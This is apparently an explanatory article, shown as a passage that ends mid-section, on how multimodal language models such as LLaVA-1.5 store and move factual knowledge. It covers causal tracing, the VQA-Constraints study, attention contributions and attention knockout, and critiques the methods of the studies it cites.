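# How multimodal language models store and transfer information

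## How does a multimodal language model take in a picture and a question?

A multimodal language model accepts images, and sometimes video or sound, together with text, and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Many of those questions require a fact that isn't in the picture. For example, a photograph of a building shows its shape and surroundings, but to name the architect, the model must have learned the name in training. Researchers call such facts parametric knowledge because they are stored in the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers learned in training and fixed afterward.

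Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, give the example of a user who supplies a photograph of the Space Needle, the observation tower in Seattle, and asks, "Which city is this building located in?" The question does not name the tower, and the city's name is not written on the building. To answer "Seattle", the model has to combine what the picture shows with a fact stored in its weights.

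LLaVA-1.5, an openly released model from 2023, is convenient to trace because it has only three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), a small projection converts those vectors to the size the language model uses, and a transformer language model (the language backbone) processes them together with the question.

### From pixels to visual tokens

In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA-1.5 around CLIP, a vision encoder originally trained to match images with their captions. They used a version that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. The 14 in its full name, ViT-L/14@336px (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024), is the patch width in pixels. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches of this width, which makes 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all.

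*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that the encoder flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector, and passes the whole sequence of vectors through its own transformer layers. In those layers, every patch's vector takes in information from the other patches. The vector for a patch of sky beside the tower can therefore contain information about the tower, so a patch's location is only a rough guide to what its vector represents.

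The projection then converts each vector to the size that the backbone uses for words. In one version of LLaVA-1.5, it converts 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). The projection in the original LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes, was a single matrix multiplication. Liu and colleagues replaced it with a two-layer network. The projection's output vectors, called visual tokens, have the same length as word vectors but don't have to match any word in the vocabulary.

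Turning the question into vectors takes fewer steps than turning the picture into vectors. A tokeniser splits the question into words or pieces of words, and a lookup table supplies one vector for each piece. LLaVA-1.5 puts the visual tokens before the question's tokens in a single sequence. With a seven-word question, that sequence contains far more visual tokens than text tokens.

The order of training helps explain where the model's facts come from. The backbone, Vicuna, learned from text before it was connected to an encoder. Liu and colleagues then used about 558,000 image–text pairs to align the projection with the backbone, and about 665,000 further examples to tune the combined model to follow instructions about pictures. These two stages took roughly 26 hours on eight graphics processors. Most of the information LLaVA-1.5 stores about the Space Needle therefore probably came from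 text.

### Inside the language backbone

The backbone is a stack of transformer layers, 32 of them in the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Every position in the sequence, whether it began as a patch or as a word, has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer adds two things to it. In the notation of Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, slightly simplified, the update is:

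h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here i is the position and ℓ is the layer. The new vector is the old vector plus the attention output a and the output m of the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer. Because layers only add to this vector, information from an early layer stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

The two additions differ in what they take as input. For the MLP layer the formula is:

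m(i, ℓ) = W₂ · σ(W₁ · (h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ)))

W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ is a simple non-linear function. Only position i appears on the right-hand side, so when the MLP layer processes the token for "building", it can use information from the visual tokens only if attention has already added it to that token's vector.

Attention is the part that combines positions. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. For a given position, a head scores the current position and all earlier ones for relevance, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds up transformed copies of those positions' vectors in those proportions:

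a(i, ℓ) = Σ over heads, Σ over positions j ≤ i, of A(i, j) · h(j, ℓ−1) · Wᵥ · Wₒ

A(i, j) is the proportion of its attention that position i assigns to position j, and Wᵥ and Wₒ are the head's own weight matrices. Attention is the only part of a layer where one position's vector affects the calculation for another. Addition, normalisation and the MLP layer all work on one position at a time. Information about the tower can therefore reach the end of the question only through attention, either directly from the visual tokens or through words in between. This lets researchers block chosen attention links and measure how much worse the answer gets.

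The limit j ≤ i, known as the causal mask, means that each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Since the picture comes before the question, the visual tokens receive nothing from the question, and the backbone computes the same vectors for the tower whether the user asks about its city or its colour. The model must therefore select what is relevant at the question's tokens or after them.

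The model predicts the answer from the vector at the last position, the final token of the prompt. After the last layer, it multiplies this vector by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "Seattle", or the first piece of it, has the highest probability. The model then appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the process for the next one.

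### Storage and transfer

The running example involves information in two places. The association between the Space Needle and Seattle is in the weights, which don't change when the user uploads a photograph. The information that this picture shows a tower with a saucer-shaped top exists only in the activations, the vectors that the model computes during one run. A different photograph would produce different activations.

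Basu and colleagues build their two main terms on this difference. Storage is how a model's weights hold facts from training, and transfer is how information from the prompt moves through those storage locations to the final output. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) compares the difference to the one philosophers draw between a standing belief and a belief active at the moment. For example, a model's weights encode that Michael Jordan plays basketball even while the model is processing a recipe.

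Attention heads transfer information between positions, but their weights can also encode facts, so storage is not confined to the MLP layers. Once a layer has retrieved "Seattle", the result is an activation like any other, and attention still has to move it to the last position unless it is already there. The model may therefore answer wrongly because its weights lack the fact, or because they contain it but the information needed to retrieve it never reaches them.

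### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

The best-known account of where facts are stored comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They rewrite the MLP formula as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

and treat each row of K as a key and the matching row of V as a value. The layer compares the incoming vector x with every key. The function f (here ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) turns each comparison into a coefficient, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its coefficient.

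In a toy version of the arithmetic, each vector has only four numbers, which stand for "Space Needle", "Eiffel Tower", "Seattle" and "Paris". The incoming vector is (2, 0.5, 0, 0), which matches the Space Needle strongly and the Eiffel Tower weakly. The layer has three memories.

| Key | Match with input | Coefficient after ReLU | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 0) |
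| (−1, 1, 0, 0) | −1.5 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 | (0, 0, 0.2, 0.2) | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) |

The contributions add up to (0, 0, 3.5, 0.5), and adding them to the residual stream gives (2, 0.5, 3.5, 0.5). "Seattle" was not in the input, but it now has the largest value in the part of the vector that represents cities, and that value came from the first row of V. Changing that row to (0, 0, 0, 2) would make the same input produce "Paris", which is the basic idea behind editing a model's facts.

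One row per fact is a simplification for teaching, and real layers are much less tidy. Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer text model with 4,096 memories in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word that came next in its key's strongest example in only up to 3.5% of cases, though this was far above chance (0.0004%). A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's memories at once. In at least 68% of the examples, the top word of the layer's combined output differed from the top word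 of every individual memory.

The key can also be defined as the whole list of coefficients. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) do this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, where they treat the second matrix as a single associative memory. In the toy example, the key would be (1.5, 0, 2.5) and its value would be the complete output. On this view, a fact is stored in the matrix as a whole and need not have its own row.

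Beckmann points out that any matrix multiplication can be described either as retrieving stored associations or as combining input features into new ones, and that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of what an MLP layer does. The formula alone therefore cannot establish that MLP layers store facts. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that interfere with a model while it is recalling a fact.

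### How text-only models recall a fact

Two such studies of text-only models shaped most of the later work on pictures. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They used causal tracing, which damages the subject's name and then restores internal values to see which ones bring the answer back. Across 1,000 statements, the damage lowered the probability of the original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position.

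In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) followed the same process from beginning to end in GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each. A typical prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", and the answer was "Apple". They found that the process has three steps.

1. Early MLP layers enrich the last token of the subject's name with many related attributes. When the researchers converted the vector for "Iron Man" into vocabulary words, the top results included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Cancelling the early MLP outputs in GPT-2 removed about 88% of this effect, while cancelling attention removed less than 30%.
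2. The relation ("is owned by") passes to the last position. Blocking this link lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%.
3. In higher layers, the last position attends to the enriched subject and extracts the attribute that fits the relation. Blocking attention to the subject at this stage lowered the probability by up to 60%.

In the third step, attention does more than copy the attribute. The correct attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among vocabulary words in the subject's vector, and attention moved it to first place. For 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the researchers found an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to the attribute. The two studies agree on the overall route, from MLP layers at the subject to attention at the end, but they differ on how early the enrichment happens and how much the attention weights themselves store.

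Both results have limits. Geva and colleagues analysed only prompts that the models answered correctly, and they note that converting intermediate vectors into words is approximate, especially in early layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP layers are important in GPT-type models but found that Qwen-based models store factual associations more in attention. This difference matters here because several widely used multimodal models are built on Qwen. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the earlier findings to support a testable hypothesis about layers but does not make a strict claim about location.

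The text-only account also relies on the prompt naming the subject, but a question about a photograph can leave the name out. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", enrichment can begin at the last token of the name. The nearest equivalent in "Which city is this building located in?" is the word "building", which fits millions of structures. The model therefore needs information from the visual tokens to identify the Space Needle before it can recall anything specific to it.

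### Adapter, native and cross-attention models

LLaVA-1.5 is an adapter model, built by joining a trained encoder to a trained backbone. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) places Qwen3-VL in the same group, although Qwen3-VL feeds visual features into its backbone at several depths, as *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes. Native models learn from images and text together from the start. In the form described in *More Than Seeing* (2026), vectors for image patches and text tokens alternate in a single transformer, which learns to predict the next text token. Recent examples include Kimi K2.5, Llama 4, Gemini and Qwen3.5-Omni, which also takes sound according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). Cross-attention models keep the picture out of the token sequence. In Flamingo, the standard example, extra attention layers inside the backbone let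 text positions draw on the output of a frozen vision encoder, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains. *CASA* (2025), which continues work on this design, points out that every backbone layer updates visual tokens placed in the sequence, whereas standard cross-attention leaves the image vectors unchanged, a difference that matters for tracing.

Papers label these designs inconsistently. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) uses "late fusion" for the adapter approach, while *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classifies LLaVA as "early fusion". *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) counts cross-attention designs as native. Checking how a model was built is safer than relying on its label.

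Developers have reasons to move towards native training. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* reports that adding pictures late gave better results on vision but worse results on text. As models grew, the drop in text performance stayed about the same, while the advantage in vision shrank with the square root of model size, so quadrupling the size halved the advantage. Many multimodal models still add vision to a backbone that learned from text alone, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026).

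Most studies of what happens inside multimodal models use adapter models with open weights. Researchers need open weights because they read and change vectors in the middle of a run, which they cannot do through a company's chat interface. Basu and colleagues studied LLaVA and a multimodal version of Microsoft's small Phi-2 model. They chose adapter models partly because these were then doing better than cross-attention models on popular benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues used four models from the LLaVA series. The backbone of an adapter model learns from text first and receives pictures only late in training, so a finding about where these models retrieve facts may not hold for a native model.

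## How does causal tracing find the layers an answer depends on?

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, built the first tool for causal tracing in a model that answers questions about pictures. They built it for BLIP, a cross-attention model made up of an image encoder, a question encoder that draws on the encoded picture, and an answer decoder that produces a one-word answer.

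The researchers tested BLIP with questions about the colour of something in a photograph. BLIP answered 80% of these correctly, compared with 26% of questions about locations and 3% of counting questions. The counting score was low because BLIP tended to write numbers as digits, while the answer key used words. The researchers damaged the picture by multiplying all 577 of its embeddings by random noise, then copied one vector at a time from an undamaged run into the damaged one. They tried noise strengths between 0.1 and 30 and settled on 5, because very little noise left almost nothing to restore and too much made restoration impossible.

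Across 200 questions, only the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the decoder had a large effect. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may not use the picture until the end, or that the final layers may override earlier ones that still have some influence. The second explanation is plausible because later layers of the question encoder take in the damaged picture again and can undo an early repair. The experiment did not test where BLIP retrieves a stored fact, because the colour of a cow is visible in the photograph.

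### Visual and textual constraints

Basu and colleagues designed their version, MultiModalCausalTrace, for questions that do need a stored fact. They describe a question as a set of constraints, which are words that the retrieved information must satisfy. In the text-only question "What city is the Space Needle in?", the constraint is "Space Needle". When the user supplies a photograph and asks "Which city is this building located in?", the constraint is "this building", which is called a visual constraint because it refers to something in the picture.

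Some questions combine a visual constraint with a textual one. For example, a user might show the model a photograph of the film director Christopher Nolan and ask, "Name a movie directed by this director in 2006?" Here "this director" is the visual constraint and "2006" is the textual constraint. A Nolan film from 2010 satisfies only the first, so the model has to use both to answer correctly. Basu and colleagues call this a multi-constraint question, and they call a question with only a visual constraint a single-constraint question. The researchers use these labels to decide which words to change.

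### Three runs of one question

The method compares three runs. The probabilities in this example are illustrative.

1. In the clean run, the model receives the photograph of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?" It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.80. The researchers save the outputs of its attention and MLP layers at every position.
2. In the corrupted run, the photograph stays the same, but "Taj Mahal" replaces "this building". The question still makes sense, but the model no longer needs the photograph to answer it. The right answer is now Agra, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.02.
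3. In the restored run, the model processes the corrupted question again, but the researchers overwrite one layer's output at one position with the saved output from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual. The researchers repeat this for each layer and position.

The score for each restoration is the indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Both terms are probabilities of the original answer, "Seattle", even though that is the wrong answer to the corrupted question. Suppose restoring MLP outputs at the constraint's last token gives these results.

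| MLP layers restored | Probability of "Seattle" | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 5, 6 and 7 together | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 0 |

Layer 2 alone recovers 0.48 of the 0.78 that the corruption removed, or about 62%. Basu and colleagues would call it a causal layer. Layer 25 has no effect at this position. They note that for some questions, no layer has an effect.

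The row for layers 5, 6 and 7 shows a window, a group of neighbouring layers that researchers restore together. A window of one is a single layer, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) defines a window of three as that layer plus the one on either side. Their real trace of "The Space Needle is in the city of" in GPT-J used a window of ten MLP layers. Noise on the tower's name had lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

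According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a high indirect effect shows that the clean values copied into the corrupted run were sufficient to restore the behaviour, but not that they were necessary. In the example, the model might still answer "Seattle" if someone disabled layer 2 in the clean run, because other layers could supply the same information.

Changing the question but not the picture can also make causal tracing miss layers the answer depends on. In LLaVA, the causal mask keeps the question from affecting the visual tokens, so their vectors are identical in the clean and corrupted runs, and copying them from one run to the other changes nothing. The method can therefore find effects only at the replaced words and later positions, even if the MLP layers at the visual tokens contribute heavily to recognising the tower.

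A restored layer can also help in more than one way. The corrupted question no longer refers to the tower in the photograph, so nothing in it prompts the model to identify the tower or recall its city. Restoring an early layer might retrieve the city, or it might only restore the reference to the photograph, and the remaining undamaged layers could then identify the tower and retrieve its city. The indirect effect would be high in both cases.

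### Why noise on the picture recovered nothing

Basu and colleagues first tried Meng and colleagues' standard method for text models, which adds Gaussian noise to the vectors for the subject's name. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of ordinary word vectors. The name usually takes up fewer than five tokens. For a question about a picture, the noise has to cover 576 visual tokens in LLaVA or 729 in multimodal Phi-2, as well as the words of the visual constraint. With this much noise, restoring MLP or attention layers did not recover the answer, even with a window of ten layers.

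Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to the amount of noise, which is plausible given the number of damaged positions. Repairing ten layers at one visual token leaves the other 575 visual tokens damaged, and attention in every later layer can add their contents to the positions that produce the answer. A single repair can restore more in a text prompt, because the last token of a short name gathers much of the relevant information, while a picture spreads its information over many more positions.

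A later experiment shows that causal tracing can still work when noise is added to the picture. In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to the whole image before it entered the vision encoder. They then restored groups of positions together, such as all the visual tokens covering an object, and found clear effects in LLaVA-1.5-7B. This suggests that the earlier tracing failed partly because it restored too few positions, but Li and colleagues also asked easier questions, which could also explain the difference.

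Replacing words avoids the problem because only a few positions differ between the runs. But the researchers copy values by position, so the new phrase should have the same number of tokens as the old one. Otherwise, the rest of the question shifts and the positions no longer match.

### The VQA-Constraints dataset

To run these traces on many questions, Basu and colleagues built a visual question answering (VQA) dataset called VQA-Constraints from three sources. OK-VQA is an existing set of general-knowledge questions about photographs. Multimodal Movies adapts text questions about film directors, and Multimodal Known adapts the factual prompts that Meng and colleagues used for their text-only traces. For the last two, the team replaced each subject's name with a phrase such as "this building", downloaded photographs through the Bing search engine, and checked that they showed the right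 subject.

The paper reports 9,700 single-constraint questions, plus 650 multi-constraint questions (150 from OK-VQA and 500 about films). But the sizes it gives for the three parts (about 5,000 for OK-VQA, 1,500 for Movies and 1,200 for Known) add up to 7,700, not 9,700. Adding the multi-constraint questions still leaves a gap of more than 1,000.

The team marked the constraints in 100 examples from each source by hand. It put these examples in a prompt for GPT-4, which marked the constraints in the remaining OK-VQA and Known questions. The team then checked and corrected GPT-4's labels. The single-constraint film questions did not need this step because they all have the same wording, "Name a movie directed by this director?", and only the photograph changes.

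The questions require different kinds of knowledge. To answer "This building is located in which city?", the model must identify a particular building, while "What flavor is this pastry?" and "What sport can you use this for?", both from OK-VQA, require it to recognise a type of thing. An average over the whole dataset combines facts about particular things with general knowledge. The Known questions are the most similar to those in text-only studies of factual recall, and Basu and colleagues used them for their main comparison with a text model.

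### Early layers in LLaVA

In LLaVA-7B, restoring a single MLP layer had the largest effect in layers 1 to 4. Restoring early attention layers had a weaker effect. A window of one layer was enough to find these layers, but a window of three gave more consistent results across questions. Basu and colleagues used the larger window for their main results, where the largest effects were again in early layers for all three parts of the dataset.

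For comparison, they traced LLaVA's text-only backbone using the original Known prompts, which name the subject. Significant effects appeared in MLP layers 4 to 7, and only with a window of at least five. They concluded that a multimodal model retrieves facts from earlier layers than a text model does.

Their plots do show a difference, but it is smaller than the labels "early" and "middle" suggest. Both ranges fall within the first quarter of the backbone's 32 layers. A wide window also makes the location less precise. If a window of five is centred on each layer, a peak at layers 4 to 7 could reflect anything from layer 2 to layer 9, which overlaps with LLaVA's range.

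The comparison also changes both the form of the question and the model. Tracing LLaVA on the text-only prompts would help separate the effect of the picture from that of LLaVA's extra training.

Averages can also hide differences between facts, so a band of layers in an averaged plot is a poor guide to where any single fact has its strongest effects. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that many had their strongest effects outside layers 4 to 9, including some at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20.

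For multi-constraint questions, Basu and colleagues also traced the words of the textual constraint, such as the year in the Nolan example. These effects were spread over early and middle layers, in both MLP and attention, and appeared only with a window of at least six layers. In multimodal Phi-2, which has a different, smaller backbone, plots for individual single-constraint questions again showed effects in early MLP and attention layers with a window of one layer. This makes it less likely that the early pattern is specific to LLaVA, but the team corrupted the question in the same way for both models, so an artefact of the method would appear in both.

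Basu and colleagues used a separate measure, attention contributions, to follow information from these layers to the last position, and also tested the layers by editing their weights.

### Does a smaller window mean less memory?

Basu and colleagues take the smaller window as a sign that LLaVA uses less parametric memory to answer a question about a picture. They likewise conclude from the six-layer window that a question with two constraints requires more memory than a question with one. Both conclusions assume that the number of layers restored together measures how much stored information the model uses. Work on text-only models gives several reasons to doubt that assumption.

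In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of measuring the effect of a window of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL. They restored the layers one at a time and added up the effects, then restored the same layers together. The two results would match if each layer contributed independently, but restoring the layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high for windows of three, five and ten layers.

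They suggest two reasons why a model might need a wider window. Several layers may jointly perform a step that no single layer can, or the wider window may stop corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers. Only the first reason has much to do with how the model stores a fact. If the second is right, a model may need a wider window simply because more corruption remains.

How researchers corrupt the input also affects the size of the peaks. In the same model, adding noise to a name produced peaks two to five times as high as replacing it with a similar name. The smallest window that shows an effect therefore depends partly on the corruption method.

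The choice of window also depends on whether the effect is measured as an absolute or a proportional change in probability. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that corruption lowers the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.10 in one model and from 0.30 to 0.10 in another, and that restoring one layer recovers half of the loss in both. The indirect effects are 0.40 and 0.10, and the second might be too faint to notice on a shared colour scale. A researcher might then widen the window for the second model, even though restoring the layer recovered the same proportion of the loss in each.

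*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which traces facts in four text models, divides each effect by the total loss because that loss varied widely between models. Palit and colleagues had done the same for BLIP, while Basu and colleagues report the difference without dividing it. Measuring effects in probabilities can make the layers look more distinct than they are. Most effects of restoring a layer add up in the scores that the model computes before softmax. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that converting those scores to probabilities exaggerates effects near a threshold and shrinks the others.

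Zhang and Nanda disregarded the large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL because the first MLP layer in GPT-2 models strongly affects the output whatever the task. They did not test LLaVA's backbone, but if it behaves similarly, restoring one very early layer could have a large effect even if that layer retrieves no fact.

LLaVA's wider window may come from tracing a textual constraint, which is a simpler explanation than having to satisfy two constraints at once. The text-only backbone already needed a window of five when the question contained just one textual constraint, and LLaVA's window for a textual constraint is close to that, at six. Basu and colleagues did show that restoring a single early layer can bring LLaVA's answer back, but that result does not establish how much memory the model uses.

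### Tracing newer models

In early 2025, *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* described causal tracing of multimodal models as still relatively limited. Later studies have extended it, but most also changed the type of question or the corruption method.

Li and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat whether a particular object was present in each of 500 photographs, and measured how much of the probability of "yes" each restoration recovered. MLP effects appeared at the visual tokens covering the object in early layers, at the object's name in the question in middle layers, and at the last position in deep layers. Attention had its strongest effect at the last position in the middle layers. A model can recognize a dog in a photograph without recalling any other fact about dogs, so these results concern recognition more than factual recall. However,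 they show that MLP layers at the visual tokens affect the answer, which the word-replacement method could not have detected.

Choosing which visual tokens to restore is difficult. S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, traced vision encoders and found that the tokens with large effects often lie outside the region the question is about. They saw a similar pattern in larger multimodal models and with different kinds of corruption. If this holds for a photograph of the Space Needle, restoring only the patches that show the tower could leave out some information the model uses to recognise it.

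The closest replication of the factual traces comes from work on making models forget people. In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) traced LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B after fine-tuning them on the faces and biographies of invented people. For picture questions, they kept the wording ("Where does this person live?") and replaced the photograph with one of someone else. For text questions, they replaced the person's name with another. They restored whole groups of positions at once and scored the full answer, since a city or an occupation can take several tokens.

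Their results for LLaVA reverse the order that Basu and colleagues found.

| Study | Question | What changes in the corrupted run | MLP layers with the largest effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | About a picture | The words of the visual constraint | 1–4 |
| Basu and colleagues | Text only, in the backbone | The named subject | 4–7 |
| Ko and colleagues | About a picture | The picture | 7–12 |
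| Ko and colleagues | Text only | The person's name | 0–5 |

A likely explanation is in the third column. Basu and colleagues changed the words of a question about a picture, and their range of layers, 1 to 4, falls within the range that Ko and colleagues found for changing a name. When Ko and colleagues changed the picture, the effects appeared in later layers and at the visual tokens, where the word-replacement method detects no effects. Ko and colleagues suggest that a name can affect the answer in early layers through its written form, while the model has to combine information from many visual tokens before a face can affect it. If so, the early layers in the first row may have more to do with processing the words "this building" than with recalling a fact about the building.

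This explanation is untested. The studies also differ in their subjects, their scoring and the source of their facts, and neither swapped both the picture and the words of the visual constraint for the same questions. The range for the text-only backbone, layers 4 to 7, doesn't quite fit the explanation because it is later than the range for names in the last row.

The two Qwen models showed the same general pattern as LLaVA, with MLP effects at the visual tokens for pictures and at the name for text. Ko and colleagues ranked the MLP layers by their effect on picture questions, leaving out layers 0 and 1. The top quarter lay between layers 7 and 13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL, but between layers 8 and 22 of 36 in Qwen3-VL. When they repeated the ranking in Qwen2.5-VL with questions about each of four other groups of 25 people, the top seven layers were the same or differed by only one. A range of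 layers found in one model may therefore not hold for another, even if it is stable within the first.

Ko and colleagues also tested whether these layers store the facts or only pass them on. They copied weights from the LLaVA model fine-tuned on facts about the invented people into the original model. If a layer only passes information on, copying its weights should add little. Copying the MLP weights alone produced 79% of the improvement from copying MLP and attention weights together, and copying the attention weights alone produced 58%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the two contributions partly overlap. When they copied the MLP weights of one more layer at a time, the largest gains came at layers 8 to 15.

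This is more direct evidence about storage than a trace, because it moves weights instead of activations. It also shows that many more layers than 1 to 4 contribute, which further weakens the case that questions about pictures draw on little memory. However, the model learned these facts in a short round of fine-tuning on curated profiles, and Ko and colleagues caution that the pattern may be sharper than for people who appear many times in web data. LLaVA may store widely repeated facts, such as the Space Needle's city, in other layers.

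## How does information travel from the picture to the answer?

Causal tracing can show that a vector helps restore the answer, but not where the information in that vector came from or where it went next. To follow the route, researchers study attention, the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. They mainly measure two things: what one position adds to another during an ordinary run (the attention contribution), and how much less probable the answer becomes when they block the link between two positions (attention knockout).

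### Attention contributions

Basu and colleagues isolate the part of a position's attention output that comes from one particular position. The contribution from position j to position i in layer ℓ is:

a(i, j, ℓ) = Σ over heads of A(i, j) · h(j, ℓ−1) · Wᵥ · Wₒ

Position i attends to position j, so information moves from j to i. A(i, j) is the proportion of i's attention that goes to j, and the rest of the formula is the transformed copy of j's vector.

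The vector matters because a position can get a lot of attention and still add very little. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a visual token whose transformed vector is (0.1, 0), and 10% to one whose transformed vector is (0, 3). The first contributes (0.06, 0) and the second (0, 0.3), so the second adds five times as much with a sixth of the attention. Basu and colleagues plot a single number for each contribution but do not explain how they get it from the vector. The vector's length would be an obvious choice.

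The study traced two links in LLaVA-7B. The first runs from each visual token to the last token of the visual constraint, such as "building" in "this building". The second runs from that token to the last position.

In all three parts of VQA-Constraints, the largest contributions from the picture came from visual tokens 540 to 576 in the first attention layer. If the tokens run row by row from the top left, these 37 tokens cover the bottom row of patches and about half of the row above it. In a photograph of the Space Needle, those patches are more likely to show the ground than the top of the tower.

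Basu and colleagues suggest that these tokens may summarise the visual information relevant to the question, but leave the idea for later work. The causal mask rules out part of this idea, because visual tokens receive nothing from the question and so can't select what is relevant to it. The backbone also doesn't combine visual tokens with one another before its first attention layer, so any summary must come from the vision encoder. A simpler explanation is that attention in the first layer may favour nearby positions, and these visual tokens are the closest to the question. Rearranging the visual tokens would help distinguish the two explanations.

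Contributions from the constraint to the last position were strongest in layers 16 and 17, about halfway through the backbone. Basu and colleagues find this counter-intuitive because their causal traces had pointed to layers 1 to 4. But the residual stream keeps what early layers add, so attention can read it many layers later. Geva and colleagues found a similar delay in text-only models.

### Predicting whether an answer is correct

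Attention contributions in layers 16 and 17 were higher on average when LLaVA answered correctly, so Basu and colleagues tested whether the average of the two layers' contributions could separate correct answers from wrong ones on Multimodal Known. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The averaged contributions had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 for the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave to its own answer.

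Confidence beats guessing by 0.26, twice the margin of attention contributions (0.13), although Basu and colleagues call it a slightly stronger predictor. But attention contributions are available after layer 17, so a developer could use them to flag a likely error about halfway through the run. Their score of 0.63 may be a little high, because Basu and colleagues identified the two layers using the same dataset on which they tested them.

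It makes sense that the prediction is weak. A strong contribution means the constraint's vector added a lot to the last position, but that vector may contain the wrong city. If LLaVA has mistaken the Space Needle for another tower, attention can transfer the mistake just as effectively.

### Attention knockout

Neither attention weights nor attention contributions show that the answer depends on a link. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) found a clear example in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which takes video with sound. Attention from the last position to the video faded through most of the network, then rose sharply at layer 31 and stayed high until the end. Most of this late attention went to a few tokens with unusually large vectors, typically the first in a video frame. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks because they attract attention without supplying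 much useful information.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues then stopped all text tokens from attending to video or sound from layer 31 onward. Accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark was 42.5%, compared with 42.2% for the ordinary model. The answers did not depend on these links, even though the links received a lot of attention.

This intervention is attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues had used on text-only models. It works by changing the mask inside the attention formula:

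A = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d + M)

Q and K contain the query and key vectors whose products give the relevance scores, and d is the length of those vectors. The mask M has a row for each position that attends and a column for each position it might attend to. An entry of 0 leaves the score unchanged, while an entry of −∞ reduces that position's share of attention to zero:

M(i, j) = −∞ if j > i, or if i is in the target set and j is in the source set; otherwise M(i, j) = 0

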